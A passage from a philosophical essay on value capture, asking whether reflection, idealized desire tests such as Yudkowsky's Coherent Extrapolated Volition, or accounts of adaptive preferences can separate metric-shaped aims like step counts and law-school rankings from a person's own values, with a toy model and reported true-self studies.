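Nguyen uses Millgram's account to explain why value capture is harmful, since people who adopt a metric unchanged have stopped adjusting their values in response to experience. Practical induction can therefore remove a metric-shaped aim only if the person is still willing to count boredom against it. The order of the person's experiences may also matter, since a climber who began with elegant climbs might interpret a miserable month of chasing grades differently from one who began by chasing grades.

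### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to specify what a superintelligent AI should try to do for humanity. The paper begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

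In the box example, Fred lacks only one fact. In a harder case, he has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

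He proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it should extrapolate those wishes in the way people would want.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, knowing more would remove many metric-shaped aims in the way that Brandt's test does. Becoming more the people we wish we were could remove others. An academic may want citations but wish she cared about them less, even if she already knows all the relevant facts about them. The proposal gives weight to that wish. The AI would even check whether she wants a given desire to count before working out what she wants overall, so it could set aside her desire for citations at the start. This helps only if she wishes she cared less. An academic who is proud of wanting citations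 would presumably want that desire to count.

Yudkowsky insisted on extrapolating people together, because nobody grows up alone and other people can make us kinder. But other people also create follower counts and league tables. He suggested that some social forces might not be worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Competition for followers seems like a good candidate for exclusion too, though the extrapolated people themselves would have to agree.

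The requirement that people's wishes agree could make some metric-shaped aims harmless without removing them. If a thousand applicants each want the only place left at the top-ranked school, their wishes conflict. The AI would then have no shared wish to act on, even though every applicant might still want the place after unlimited reflection.

For everyday life, Yudkowsky recommended much more caution. He measured the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the present person. The woman with the step counter might agree as soon as she hears that her last two thousand steps are useless, which would be a short distance. A medium distance would take long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find her own volition incomprehensible. He thought people should stay within short distances when they help their friends, because they extrapolate badly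 and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the woman has heard the argument and still wants the walk, her friend should drop the subject.

Yudkowsky hoped the process would bring out the best in people but said he wasn't sure it would, and he took seriously the possibility that most people's extrapolated wishes would be selfish. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the result and could stop it but not change it. He also warned that he might scrap the idea the following year. So the proposal gives people who wish to be rid of a metric-shaped aim several ways to lose it, but it contains no argument that everyone would have that wish.

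### Standing outside society

Status is a hard case for all of these accounts, because people care about many metrics mainly as a way to compare themselves with others. A person can understand exactly how a ranking works, have plenty of experience near the top of it, and still want to be above her colleagues.

One philosopher imagined a ghost version of himself that could leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time with endless patience, and watch how things would have gone if he had acted differently. He was inclined to trust its advice. In an online discussion about idealized values, a commenter asked whether the ghost would inherit his desire for status, and how that would affect its thinking.

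The philosopher answered that the ghost would begin by wanting status as much as he did. But it would be outside society and couldn't get status in any normal form. It might try to impress imaginary peers or win status for the man it had left behind. He generally felt that it would lose interest, because from the ghost's position he would be one small creature among a great many. He added that the ghost could still take his desire for status into account when advising him.

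The commenter was not persuaded. He saw no reason to imagine his own idealized self going the same way unless there was a fact about how people ought to idealize themselves, and he didn't know of one. He was still unsure how idealization should handle status.

The ghost's change of heart is believable, since people sometimes care less about a rivalry at work after a few months in another country, and the ghost is much further removed from its old life. But the philosopher designed the ghost to be alone, and its solitude accounts for much of the change. Some accounts of idealization instead imagine many copies of a person who argue, trade and vote until they reach a view. Those copies would have an audience, and some would win more arguments than others, so a desire for status might thrive among them. The same could happen in Yudkowsky's version, in which people grow up together.

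Solitude may be the better condition for finding out what a person values, since status-seeking may distort her judgment. But anyone who argues this way assumes from the start that the desire for status is a distortion. A person who considers it one of her values could complain that the ghost has lost touch with her, as someone who moves abroad can lose touch with friends she still had every reason to love.

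### Aims that would survive

Reflection can remove a metric-shaped aim only if the aim depends on a condition that reflection changes. The person may believe something false about the metric, she may never have lived without it, or she may want it because of her position among other people. Many metric-shaped aims probably depend on at least one of these conditions. John and Shelley may have had no idea how little their extra steps did for them, and perhaps neither had spent a holiday without counting in years. Many applicants who want the top-ranked school have never visited it and would not want it if nobody else had heard of it.

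But a runner who wants to bring down her marathon time may already know exactly what the time measures and what it leaves out, so that she has no false belief to correct. She may have tried running without a watch for whole seasons and found it dull. If she trains alone and tells nobody her results, solitude would be nothing new to her. She may not wish that she cared less, either. As far as anyone can tell, such a runner likes to see the number fall and would go on liking it after any amount of reflection on the facts.

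A defender of reflection could accept this and say that her aim suits her, as the difficulty scale suits some climbers. He could also insist that she would lose interest if she thought for longer, but he would have to say what she would discover. More information about marathons won't settle the matter by itself, since she already has the information and still has to decide what to care about.

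## The view that metrics shape reflection itself

The case for reflection assumes that the marathon runner deciding what to care about can think independently enough of the stopwatch to judge it. Similarly, an applicant who pictures an ordinary day at the top-ranked law school needs to judge it by tastes that the rankings haven't already changed. Nguyen's work gives several reasons to doubt that people can do this. If he is right, someone could reflect sincerely, come away wanting the metric more than before, and feel sure she had thought the matter through.

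### Why numbers are easy to believe

Suppose a magazine ranks one law school 4th and another 31st, but an applicant has visited both and senses that she would fit in better at the second. Nguyen thinks the ranking has an unjustified advantage over her own impression. He explains this by "cognitive fluency", psychologists' term for how easy information feels to process. People use this feeling as a rough guide to truth, which is often sensible, because they tend to process information more easily in subjects they know well. But psychologists have found that people are also more willing to accept a claim because it is familiar or appears in a more legible font.

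Numbers are familiar to everyone. A rank of 4 is easier to take in than an impression of how the students talked to each other, and the applicant may mistake that ease for a sign that the ranking is right. Nguyen can cite historians and social scientists who found that people trust figures simply because they are figures. The link to fluency is his own suggestion, though. The findings about fonts and familiarity are also about what people believe and may not apply to what they value.

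A rough check is to ask whether the applicant would have been just as drawn to the 31st school if the magazine had used a different formula and ranked it 4th. If so, her preference would have followed the ranking whatever it contained, which is a reason to distrust the ranking's influence, though not a conclusive one. Most people who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few of them think they should stop loving their own.

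### Aims that are easy to defend

People often work out what they want by explaining it to someone else, and some aims are much easier to explain than others. A runner who says she wants to finish a marathon in under four hours doesn't have to explain further. Nguyen's examples of things that are harder to explain include a love of some weird old comedy and the comfort of a sour cabbage casserole on a bleak day.

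Metrics are easy to explain because the people who design them remove whatever a stranger wouldn't understand. Nguyen takes an example from Theodore Porter, a historian of quantification. The English once measured land in hides, each the amount of land needed to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only people who knew the area could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere. A distant official can add up acres without knowing the soil, but he can't work out from the total how many families the land can feed.

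People who can explain something usually understand it, so an academic who can state her aim to anyone in one sentence may conclude that she knows what she wants better than she did when she could only talk vaguely about cells. In a preprint of his paper, Nguyen writes that crisp expressions of value have a "competitive advantage" in both private reasoning and public justification. Public justification could easily influence private reasoning. If the academic has spent years defending her work to committees by its citations, that practised defence will probably come to mind first when she thinks about her work alone. Psychologists' experiments on how giving reasons affects people's choices bear on this suggestion.

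She may also know that she is telling the committee what it wants to hear. Nguyen accepts that people can use metrics in reports and funding requests while keeping them at "emotional arm's length", so practice in defending a metric doesn't always lead people to value it.

### The relief of a clear aim

Nguyen, who has also written a good deal about games, thinks they appeal to players partly because players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. Outside games, people's values conflict, and success is often hard to judge. Someone who adopts a metric in ordinary life gets some of the relief of a game. If her friends adopt the same metric, she and her friends also understand each other more easily.

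Careful reflection takes that relief away, at least for a while. When the woman with the step counter asks herself on Sunday whether she had a good week, she has to weigh a missed dinner against her health and her enjoyment of the walks, with no obvious way to add them up. Then she remembers that she met her target every day. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated something enough. The step count may give her that feeling before she has finished thinking about the dinner.

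Metrics can also keep people from starting to reflect, by hiding that there was a decision to make. *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from Nguyen's *The Score*, gives the example of a 1948 cost-benefit analysis for American national parks that valued each visitor's enjoyment at 12.5 cents a day. A reader could check every sum, find no mistakes, and never notice that someone had simply chosen that number.

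In one of Nguyen's lectures, a student objected that some goals are already objective, since anyone who wants to be fit and healthy can measure weight loss. Nguyen asked when everyone had started thinking that health meant weight loss. The class laughed nervously, and some students said afterwards that the point was obvious but they were shocked that they had needed someone to make it. The story is evidence for both sides, because these students hadn't noticed the substitution by themselves but saw it as soon as Nguyen asked about it.

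People can also have clear aims without metrics. One of Nguyen's own rules is to exercise every day until he starts to get a "pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling". He can follow this rule because he recognises the feeling, but no institution could use it, because different officials couldn't apply it consistently to different people. So a person doesn't need a device to give her a clear aim, though she does need to know herself fairly well.

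### What people stop noticing

Reflection depends on what people notice about their lives. In Railton's and Millgram's accounts, people improve their aims by noticing how their lives are going. Someone might notice, for example, that an unplanned evening with a friend turned out better than reaching a step goal.

Nguyen (2022), in *Value Collapse*, argues that values direct attention. People look longer and more carefully at what they think matters, so someone with a very explicit value will tend to neglect whatever falls outside it. His 2024 paper gives the example of a businessperson who thinks that only money matters and immediately dismisses art and philosophy. Such a person sees a painting but gives it little thought. A very explicit value also seems finished, as though there were nothing more to learn about what is worth wanting. The businessperson could then reflect at length on a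 lifetime of brief, inattentive gallery visits and conclude that art has little to offer.

A widely used metric can even remove the experiences that would have counted against it. In *Objectivity Laundering*, Nguyen describes the hundred-point scale for rating wine. Professional tasters score wines without food to keep the scores stable, because a wine that is wonderful with roast chicken may be overpowered by a peppery steak. High scores sell wine, so many winemakers now produce big, bombastic wines that do well in these tastings but are usually uninteresting with a meal. A person who grew up drinking them might never experience how well a wine can go with food, which the scale doesn't measure.

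Something similar happened to law schools. According to Espeland and Sauder, the sociologists whose research Nguyen uses, a school that kept to a distinctive mission usually fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their missions and concentrated on the ranking. Today's applicant can follow Brandt's advice exactly, vividly picturing a day at each school, but she has fewer real alternatives to compare because the schools differ less than they once did.

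Captured people can still notice some things their metrics leave out. Nguyen noticed that chasing harder climbs made him miserable, and he changed how he climbed. But pain and misery are hard to ignore. Narrowed attention seems more likely to hide a less obvious loss, such as a friend no longer inviting someone to dinner.

### The wholehearted captured person

One might expect a person who has adopted somebody else's metric to show signs of inner conflict. The philosopher in graduate school works on technical papers that bore him, and the walker misses her friend. Several methods for finding out what people really want rely on conflicts like these. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a conflict between a person's considered self and an impulsive one, and Yudkowsky's Fred hates Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody.

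But Nguyen points out that a captured person can be wholehearted. He contrasts value capture with alienation, which many philosophers describe as being divided against oneself, unable to identify with one's work, and depressed. His example is the capitalist who is "all-in for money", identifies completely with the work and has plenty of energy for it. Value capture has simplified this person's values in ways that suit an institution.

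A test for inner conflict finds nothing in this case. The person may have had more conflict before, when she cared about several things and had to choose between them. If an interviewer asks whether she ever wishes she cared less about money, she will truthfully say no. A period of quiet reflection won't create a conflict either, because she has no competing values.

A lack of inner conflict is poor evidence for or against value capture. A violinist who practises all day and never wishes she were doing anything else shows no inner conflict, but her values need not have been captured. Nguyen's other examples include academics who pursue highly ranked journals although their work feels meaningless, and a test for inner conflict would identify many of them.

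### Desires that pass the tests

Nguyen once tried to explain the harm of value capture as a loss of autonomy. He abandoned that version of the paper because he could not defend it against what he learned from other philosophers, especially feminist critics of idealized accounts of autonomy. Some of them had already studied people who sincerely want what an unjust society has taught them to want.

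Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that full information is not enough to remove "deformed desires", such as the slavish desires of some women living under oppression. An "informed desire test", such as Brandt's, counts a desire as rational if it meets conditions such as full information and the absence of psychosis. In her view, these tests do not exclude deformed desires.

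Suppose a woman grew up where everyone expected wives to obey their husbands, and she now wants to obey hers. Someone tells her how other couples live, what she could earn, and how a court would divide the property if she left. She may already know most of this and feel sorry for the other wives. Her desire can pass the test because none of these facts contradicts it and she is sane.

Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant. The features that make these desires deformed also make it irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth to adopt them. A woman who appreciated her equal worth would have reason to reject a desire to be subordinate, even if learning more about marriage did not change her mind.

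The negative half of this argument applies well to metrics. If an upbringing can produce a desire that full information does not remove, perhaps ten years in a profession where people constantly talk about rankings can too. Superson's remedy, appreciating one's equal worth, is less suitable. An academic who feels worthless whenever a journal rejects her may need it, but a walker can be certain that she is everyone's equal and still want to protect her step-count streak, and the step counter does not oppress her. A philosopher would need some other condition to exclude the walker's desire, and would have to defend it as a claim about what people ought to value.

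This view also risks condemning too many choices. One critic of Superson describes six ways a person's choices can relate to deformed desires and argues that her approach can't properly separate them. A woman may defer to her husband because she thinks she is worth less than he is, or because deferring is safest in her situation. Similarly, an applicant may want a high-ranked school because she worships the ranking, or because she knows employers do.

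According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology*, feminist philosophers also ask whether women contribute to their own oppression when they satisfy deformed desires. A milder version of that question applies to rankings. Each applicant who picks the highest-ranked school that will take her gives schools another reason to pursue a higher rank, which leaves later applicants with less to choose from.

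### Approval and status

Brandt wanted to exclude the influence of other people's prestige from his procedure. That may be impossible if the standards people use to judge their desires come from a wish for approval.

The commenter who asked how the ghost would deal with status later made a broader argument. Researchers who want AI systems to learn human values often picture people who suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to reason their way to something better. He thinks this describes moral philosophers, the researchers themselves and few others. He suspects that for most people morality is what the journalist Will Storr, in his book *The Status Game*, calls a "virtue game", in which people earn status by displaying virtue and come to experience their own group's rules as plain facts.

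Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who gives a kidney to her brother can hardly do it anonymously. His stronger evidence is that moral rules differ greatly between societies and periods, yet people in each feel certain of their own.

If Storr is right, someone who reflects on her aims will mostly check them against what her group admires. Rankings and follower counts are a convenient record of who is admired, so reflecting could easily make her more attached to these metrics.

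One reply to the argument is that philosophers play status games too, in a group that rewards different things. This seems true, and it weakens the contrast between them and everyone else. It also suggests that a desire for status can sometimes improve reflection, because in some groups people gain status by finding a good objection to their own view. Another reply is that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that status games and moral displays affect only what they pretend to value. This reply fits badly with the fact that many people keep up streaks that nobody else can see.

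Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory about why they might. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he proposes that the human brain has an innate source of motivation that he calls "Approval Reward". A person feels good when a friend she is talking to seems pleased with her. In time, imagining the friend's reaction has the same effect, even when the friend isn't there. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day in most people.

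Byrnes applies the theory to desires about desires. Someone may want candy but wish she didn't, or dislike homework but wish she liked it. Byrnes thinks such wishes come mostly, though not exclusively, from Approval Reward, whereas people often assume that the wish comes from reason and the craving from human nature. In his view, a person endorses roughly those desires that her friends and heroes would admire if they could see them. Her friends can't read her mind, but her brain's reward system can respond to her thoughts, so she can feel proud or ashamed of a desire she has never mentioned to anyone.

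If this is right, it affects Yudkowsky's hope that people would drop some desires as they became more like the people they wish they were. An academic whose colleagues admire ambition may feel proud of wanting citations and ashamed of wanting to spend the afternoon in the garden. When she reflects, she will resolve to garden less. Reflecting alone wouldn't necessarily help, because she would still imagine what her colleagues think.

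On this theory, people don't always come to favour metrics, though. If the academic most admires an old teacher who never looked at rankings, the same process would make her want to stop looking at them too. Byrnes also says that the process doesn't push people to preserve their current desires, since they will be happy to change if their friends admire change.

Byrnes offers all this as a hypothesis and says he hasn't worked out all the details in humans. The claim about endorsed desires is also hard to test, because for almost any desire one could think of somebody, living or dead, who would have approved. If a novelist is proud of her writing although everyone she knows wants her to get a proper job, Byrnes could say that she wants to impress dead novelists.

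### The order of a person's experiences

The philosopher who imagined the ghost worries that even a person with full information might arrive at very different values depending on the order in which she learned things.

Suppose two students each spend a year in a department obsessed with rankings and a year with a teacher who ignores rankings, but in opposite orders. The student who starts in the department may find the teacher charming but unserious, while the one who starts with the teacher may find the department absurd. After two years they have had the same experiences and know the same facts, but each has interpreted the second year in light of the first.

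Asking each student whether she trusts the way she reached her values may not distinguish them, because both may say yes. A student who has come to value rank will be grateful for the year that taught her to take it seriously. The philosopher makes a similar point about a novel that turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist would regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing beforehand and as an insight afterwards.

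One answer is to reflect in small steps, so that a person defers only to a slightly better-informed version of herself, who then chooses the next step. This would guard against sudden conversions, but it seems less useful against metrics, which often replace a person's original values gradually. People who started wearing a Fitbit for their health, and years later had forgotten about health, may never have made a change that looked unreasonable at the time.

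Another answer is that the order may not matter much, because almost every route may lead a given person to roughly the same values, or at least to values that agree on the important points. The philosopher takes this possibility seriously, and notes that hardly any version of him would end up devoted to eating bricks. But plenty of thoughtful people want a high rank, so some routes could plausibly lead to that desire while others don't.

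### A toy model

Whether reflection weakens or strengthens a metric-shaped aim may depend on which of two effects is larger. A toy model, with all its numbers invented, can show how they interact.

Let *w* be the metric's share of the weight in a person's thinking, with everything else she cares about making up the rest. The odds of the metric against everything else are then *w*/(1 − *w*). Each round of reflection multiplies these odds by two numbers:

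- *c* is the metric's advantage in clarity. It is above 1 if the metric is easier to believe, defend and keep in mind than her other values.
- *d* is the correction from experience. It is 1 if she learns nothing from how her life is going, and below 1 if what she learns counts against the metric.

After *n* rounds:

odds = starting odds × (c × d)ⁿ

Suppose the metric starts with a weight of 0.20, which gives odds of 0.25, and *c* is 1.5.

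| Rounds of reflection | Weight if d = 1 | Weight if d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Reflection strengthens the metric whenever *c* × *d* is greater than 1. If *c* is 1.5, reflection weakens the metric only when experience brings *d* below two-thirds. When *d* is above two-thirds, each further round of reflection strengthens the metric, and after nine rounds with no correction its weight is 0.91.

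The model also helps explain what different kinds of reflection might achieve. A person who vividly pictures a day at the lower-ranked law school gives her other values some of the clarity that numbers already have, which lowers *c*. A climber who pays attention to his own dread lowers *d*. If he goes back to paying attention only to grades, *d* rises towards 1 again.

In the simple model, the order of experiences doesn't matter, because multiplying the same numbers in any order gives the same result. Nguyen's point about attention suggests a way to make it matter. Suppose that the more weight a metric has, the less a person notices anything that counts against it, so that *d* = 0.5 + 0.5*w*. With *c* still at 1.5, reflection now weakens any metric that starts with a weight below one-third and strengthens any that starts above it. After ten rounds, a starting weight of 0.20 falls to 0.04,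 while a starting weight of 0.40 rises to 0.66.

Suppose a student starts at exactly one-third. She spends a year in the ranking-obsessed department, which doubles the odds, and a year with the teacher, which halves them, and she reflects once in between. If the department comes first, she ends at 0.36, and further reflection will strengthen the metric. If the teacher comes first, she ends at 0.31, and further reflection will weaken it.

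Even this version lumps together everything else a person cares about, and it leaves out the friends who might ask her the right question. It also misses application capture, since an academic who gives all the weight to understanding would have a *w* of zero even if she judged understanding by citations. Nor does it show whether a rising weight is a mistake. The runner who loves to see her marathon time fall may have learned from years of experience that running against the clock suits her. Her *d* would then be 1 or higher, and she would look much the same in the model as someone who has stopped noticing anything else.

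## The view that a metric-shaped value can be a person's own

Calling the runner's wish for a faster marathon a distortion requires saying what it distorts. A map can distort a coastline because there is a real coastline to compare it with, but nobody has found a set of original values that a person held before parents, friends and rankings had any influence. If there is no such set, a metric-shaped aim may be as fully a person's own as any other aim.

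### Values learned from other people

The runner got her aim from other people. Somebody else decided that a marathon is 42.195 kilometres long, and she wants to finish in under four hours rather than under 241 minutes because people like round numbers. But a love of jazz and a religious faith also have social origins, as Nguyen accepts.

This is partly why he gave up his earlier argument that value capture violates people's autonomy. He changed his mind because of work on "relational autonomy", or how people's relationships and social position affect their ability to govern themselves. For the argument to work, he would need a condition that ordinary, socially acquired values meet but captured values don't.

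Such a condition is hard to write down. If an aim is autonomous only when the person would have formed it without social pressure, the condition excludes a student's wish to attend the top-ranked law school, but it also excludes a woman's love of the folk songs her family sang every Sunday. If an aim is autonomous when the person endorses it after thinking about it, her love of the songs qualifies, but so does the wholehearted capitalist's pursuit of money. A successful condition would have to admit the first and exclude the second without assuming that songs are better than money.

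Nguyen has not rejected the autonomy argument altogether, and leaves open whether somebody could produce a better version of it. He lists three possible harms of value capture: loss of autonomy, loss of the richness that very explicit values leave out, and poor fit between standardized values and particular people. He is most undecided about autonomy. In another footnote, he claims that devices such as Fitbits significantly undermine "procedural autonomy", which concerns how people deliberate. This claim is a little hard to reconcile with his indecision. But he bases the paper's case on poor fit, so he doesn't need to show that a captured value is not really the person's own.

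### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar argument about people's "true" preferences. Many behavioural economists attribute people's inconsistent choices to errors, then try to work out what each person would choose without those errors. A government that follows their advice can claim to be giving people what they want by their own standards.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that this method treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell that interferes with those preferences. They argue that psychology doesn't support this picture, and that removing someone's reasoning errors doesn't necessarily leave them with consistent preferences.

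A common example in this debate is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever food is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. She could know everything there is to know about cake, reason perfectly, and still want whichever she sees first. So although the position of the food seems irrelevant, neither choice has to be a mistake, and she can't work out by logic that she really prefers fruit.

The same problem affects hypothesis B, that the woman with the step counter valued dinner more than the walk but the visible count distracted her. This assumes that how much she values each is fixed, whether or not she sees the count. She may instead like dinner more when the counter is in a drawer and the walk more when it is on her wrist. Life without a counter is also only one situation, and someone who thinks it reveals what she really values has to explain why her feelings there should carry more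 weight.

Infante and colleagues' argument allows that the woman can still be wrong about facts, for example if she believes that her last two thousand steps protect her heart and they don't. The argument is also compatible with reflective preferences, which needn't be consistent, but it is a much bigger problem for idealized preferences. A researcher who corrects a person's biases one at a time, expecting to reach her real values eventually, may find only that she feels differently in different places.

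### Preferences adapted to circumstances

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster made the fox a standard example of adaptive preferences, which people form in response to the options they have. Philosophers have often been suspicious of these preferences, and a student's desire for whatever the rankings reward seems to deserve some of that suspicion.

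Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational and worth pursuing. For example, a pianist who injures her hand may come to prefer teaching. It would be odd to tell her that she should keep wanting to perform because an injury changed her preference. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse them on appropriate reflection.

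Law school applicants may have adapted in a similar way once most schools gave up their distinctive missions. An applicant who would have loved a school devoted to local activism finds that few are left, and comes to care about rank. On Bruckner's view, that history doesn't discredit her preference. But his test relies on reflection, so if the rankings have changed how she reflects, her endorsement is weaker evidence. The comparison with the fox also covers only some cases. The fox can't reach the grapes, but an academic who comes to want citations could still pursue understanding. She has adapted to what her colleagues can count.

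Serene Khader sets a more demanding standard for criticizing someone's preferences in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about development work with women living in deprivation. In her account, a preference is "inappropriately adaptive" if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support such flourishing, and she might well give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader doesn't assume that such a person lacks autonomy. For example, a woman who eats less than she needs so that her sons can eat more may be making a sensible bargain in a terrible situation.

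Few metric-shaped aims meet this standard. The runner is healthy and has friends, and the student will probably be fine at the top-ranked school even if she would have been happier elsewhere. Nguyen mentions people who pursue step counts even though it hurts their knees. They come closer, but most of them bought their step counters in comfortable circumstances. So Khader would give outsiders little reason to discount these aims, whereas Superson would look for a failure to appreciate one's own worth. But basic flourishing doesn't require much, and someone can have it and still spend thirty years on work that bores her.

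### Choosing to be motivated by a score

Many people choose to be influenced by a metric. They buy a step counter or sign up to Duolingo, a language-learning app that awards points and levels, because they have tried to exercise or learn Italian before and given up. This is gamification, the use of game-like elements in ordinary life. Nguyen accepts that it often works, and that it can look like an aid to autonomy because it helps people overcome weakness of will. A woman who has wanted to speak Italian for ten years seems more in charge of her life if the points get her to do her lessons.

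*Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, a short reply to Nguyen, argues that he overlooks the thinking people do before they start using a metric. On this view, a Fitbit owner reflects when she decides to buy the device and set it up. Afterwards she is like a man who wears the same suit every day to avoid thinking about clothes. The reply tentatively suggests that it is harmless for her not to reflect further if she adopted the metric willingly and periodically checks that her original reasons still hold.

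That seems right, but someone who makes those checks is using the step count as a controlled proxy, which Nguyen does not object to. The harder case is a person who chose the device once and has never reconsidered. Nguyen compares her consent to accepting an iPhone's licence agreement. She agreed and is responsible for agreeing, but she could only accept or reject the whole package.

People can also do something "willingly" under a good deal of pressure. The reply gives the example of Snapchat's streaks, which count the consecutive days on which two users have exchanged photographs. At the writer's secondary school, keeping up a streak became a way to show that one cared about a friendship, which was hard on anyone who didn't take part. A teenager who keeps up twelve streaks has chosen to do so, but she would have risked twelve friendships by refusing. Metrics at school and at work often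 involve similar pressure, so an adult buying a Fitbit for herself is an unusually favourable case.

Gamification can cure weakness of will only if the person wants something besides the points. If a learner wants to speak Italian, the points help her do what she already thinks she should. If she comes to want only the points, she may switch to easy exercises that teach her nothing, while feeling that she is showing great self-discipline.

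Even so, the points might be her own value. Some philosophers argue that a person's mind can include things outside her body, such as a notebook she uses to remember things. Nguyen suggests that a device with a built-in standard of success can become part of someone's mind in the same way, as an "extended value system". This worries him because other people create and maintain the standard. But someone who accepts that a forgetful man's notebook contains his own memories has some reason to accept that a step counter contains its user's own values.

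### Five ways to tell a captured value from a chosen one

A runner may want to finish a marathon in under four hours, and a student may want to attend the top-ranked law school. Most people would probably guess that the runner chose her aim and that the student absorbed hers from a magazine's rankings. A good criterion for whether a value is a person's own would explain why that guess is right or show that it is wrong.

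The runner's aim and the student's aim both came from outside, so origin alone can't separate them. We could instead ask, as Nguyen does, whether each person adapted the aim she was given. The runner took the four-hour target exactly as thousands of other runners do. The student may have spent a month on a spreadsheet in which rank counts for 60% of a school's score and sunshine for 5%. If so, she did better than the runner by this criterion, although her spreadsheet may mostly reproduce the magazine's list.

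**Would any other score have served as well?** The student might have wanted whichever school a different formula ranked first, which suggests that she wants the rank and has little interest in the school. The runner wouldn't accept just any number in place of her time, since she doesn't care how many steps she takes or how many people follow her online.

This criterion matches the common guess, but it gives the wrong result in other cases. A student who needs a prestigious degree to influence immigration policy would also follow whichever ranking employers read, but she is using the ranking as a tool. And the runner might have been equally happy with a target of 3 hours 55 minutes, or with a marathon two kilometres shorter. Whether another score would have worked as well depends on how different that score is allowed to be.

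**Would the aim survive without the metric?** If the magazine stopped publishing its list and the student lost interest in the school the next day, it would be fair to suspect that she had only ever wanted to attend the top-ranked school. But the runner's aim can't survive without clocks, because it is an aim about a time. Likewise, nobody can want to win at chess in a world without the rules of chess, and this is no reason to think that chess players have been captured.

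Some people also pass this criterion when they should fail it. The student could go on wanting last year's top school for decades after the ranking disappeared, because she and everyone she knows had learned to admire the school. Her wish would have survived because the ranking had affected her so deeply. It is more useful to ask what each person enjoys when the score is gone. The runner has already tried whole seasons without a watch and found them dull, which shows that the watch adds something to her running, but not whether that is a good thing.

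One way to tell whether a metric-shaped value is a person's own is to ask whether she trades it off against other goods. Nguyen relies on this test in his example of the immigration lawyer, who cares about a school's rank but would accept a somewhat lower-ranked one for better training. Someone who never accepts a lower score for the sake of anything else seems more likely to have been captured by the metric.

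But people refuse to trade off plenty of things that aren't metrics. The philosopher Susan Wolf described "moral saints", who spend so much time feeding the hungry that they have none left for Victorian novels or the oboe. *Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?* counts them as captured, with utility or some other moral quality as the metric. That seems doubtful, since a saint may have come to her devotion through long experience of poverty, and no institution scores her. By the same criterion, the parents of a very sick child would also be captured.

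Captured people can also make trade-offs. The student might accept the third-ranked school for a full scholarship and still judge legal education entirely by rank. Since Nguyen's definition concerns what dominates someone's thinking in one part of life, we would have to look at trade-offs within that part, such as whether the student would give up ten places for better teaching or the runner would accept a slower time for a prettier course. The runner probably wouldn't if she cares only about her time on race days. So this criterion, like the ones about adaptation and the scoreboard, can count against the runner more than the student, though most people would have guessed the opposite.

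**Does living by the value go well?** The runner looks forward to her training and is absorbed in it, while the student is bored by the end of her first term. On Millgram's account of practical induction, these experiences give the runner a reason to keep her aim and the student a reason to revise hers.

This criterion tells us something important about an aim, but it doesn't settle whether the aim is the person's own, because an aim can go well or badly whether or not it is borrowed. The student might love the top-ranked school for its library and her flatmates, and be just as happy at the school ranked 31st. She might also judge how things are going by her grades, which are another metric. A man who gives up his job to care for his dying father may be exhausted and miserable for a year without doubting that this is what he values.

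### Judging someone's true self

People are still willing to judge which desires are really someone's own. Psychologists have studied these judgments by asking about the "true self", the part of someone that makes them who they are deep down.

In the first study in Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), 130 people read short stories about a person who had changed. Some changes were for the better, such as a neglectful father becoming a loving one, some were for the worse, and some were neutral, such as a new preference between cats and dogs. For each story, participants chose whether the change came from the person's true self, his "surface self", or neither. They were more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the true self.

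A second study, with 201 people, included changes towards conservative values, such as from atheism to religion, and towards liberal ones, such as from sexism to egalitarianism. Conservatives and liberals were each more inclined than the other group to see the true self in changes towards their own side's values.

Those samples were small, but both findings have held up in a larger one. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the two studies with 803 Americans. In the first study, each participant read four stories each of good, bad and neutral changes, and on average attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones to the true self. The gap between good and bad varied by story. In the one about alcoholism, 65% of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, compared with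 35% of those who read about a change for the worse. In a story about a boss, the figures were 44% for the change for the better and 59% for the change for the worse.

The second study's result was much stronger in the replication than in the original. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that the person's true self had emerged:

| Participants | Average for liberal changes | Average for conservative changes |
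|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

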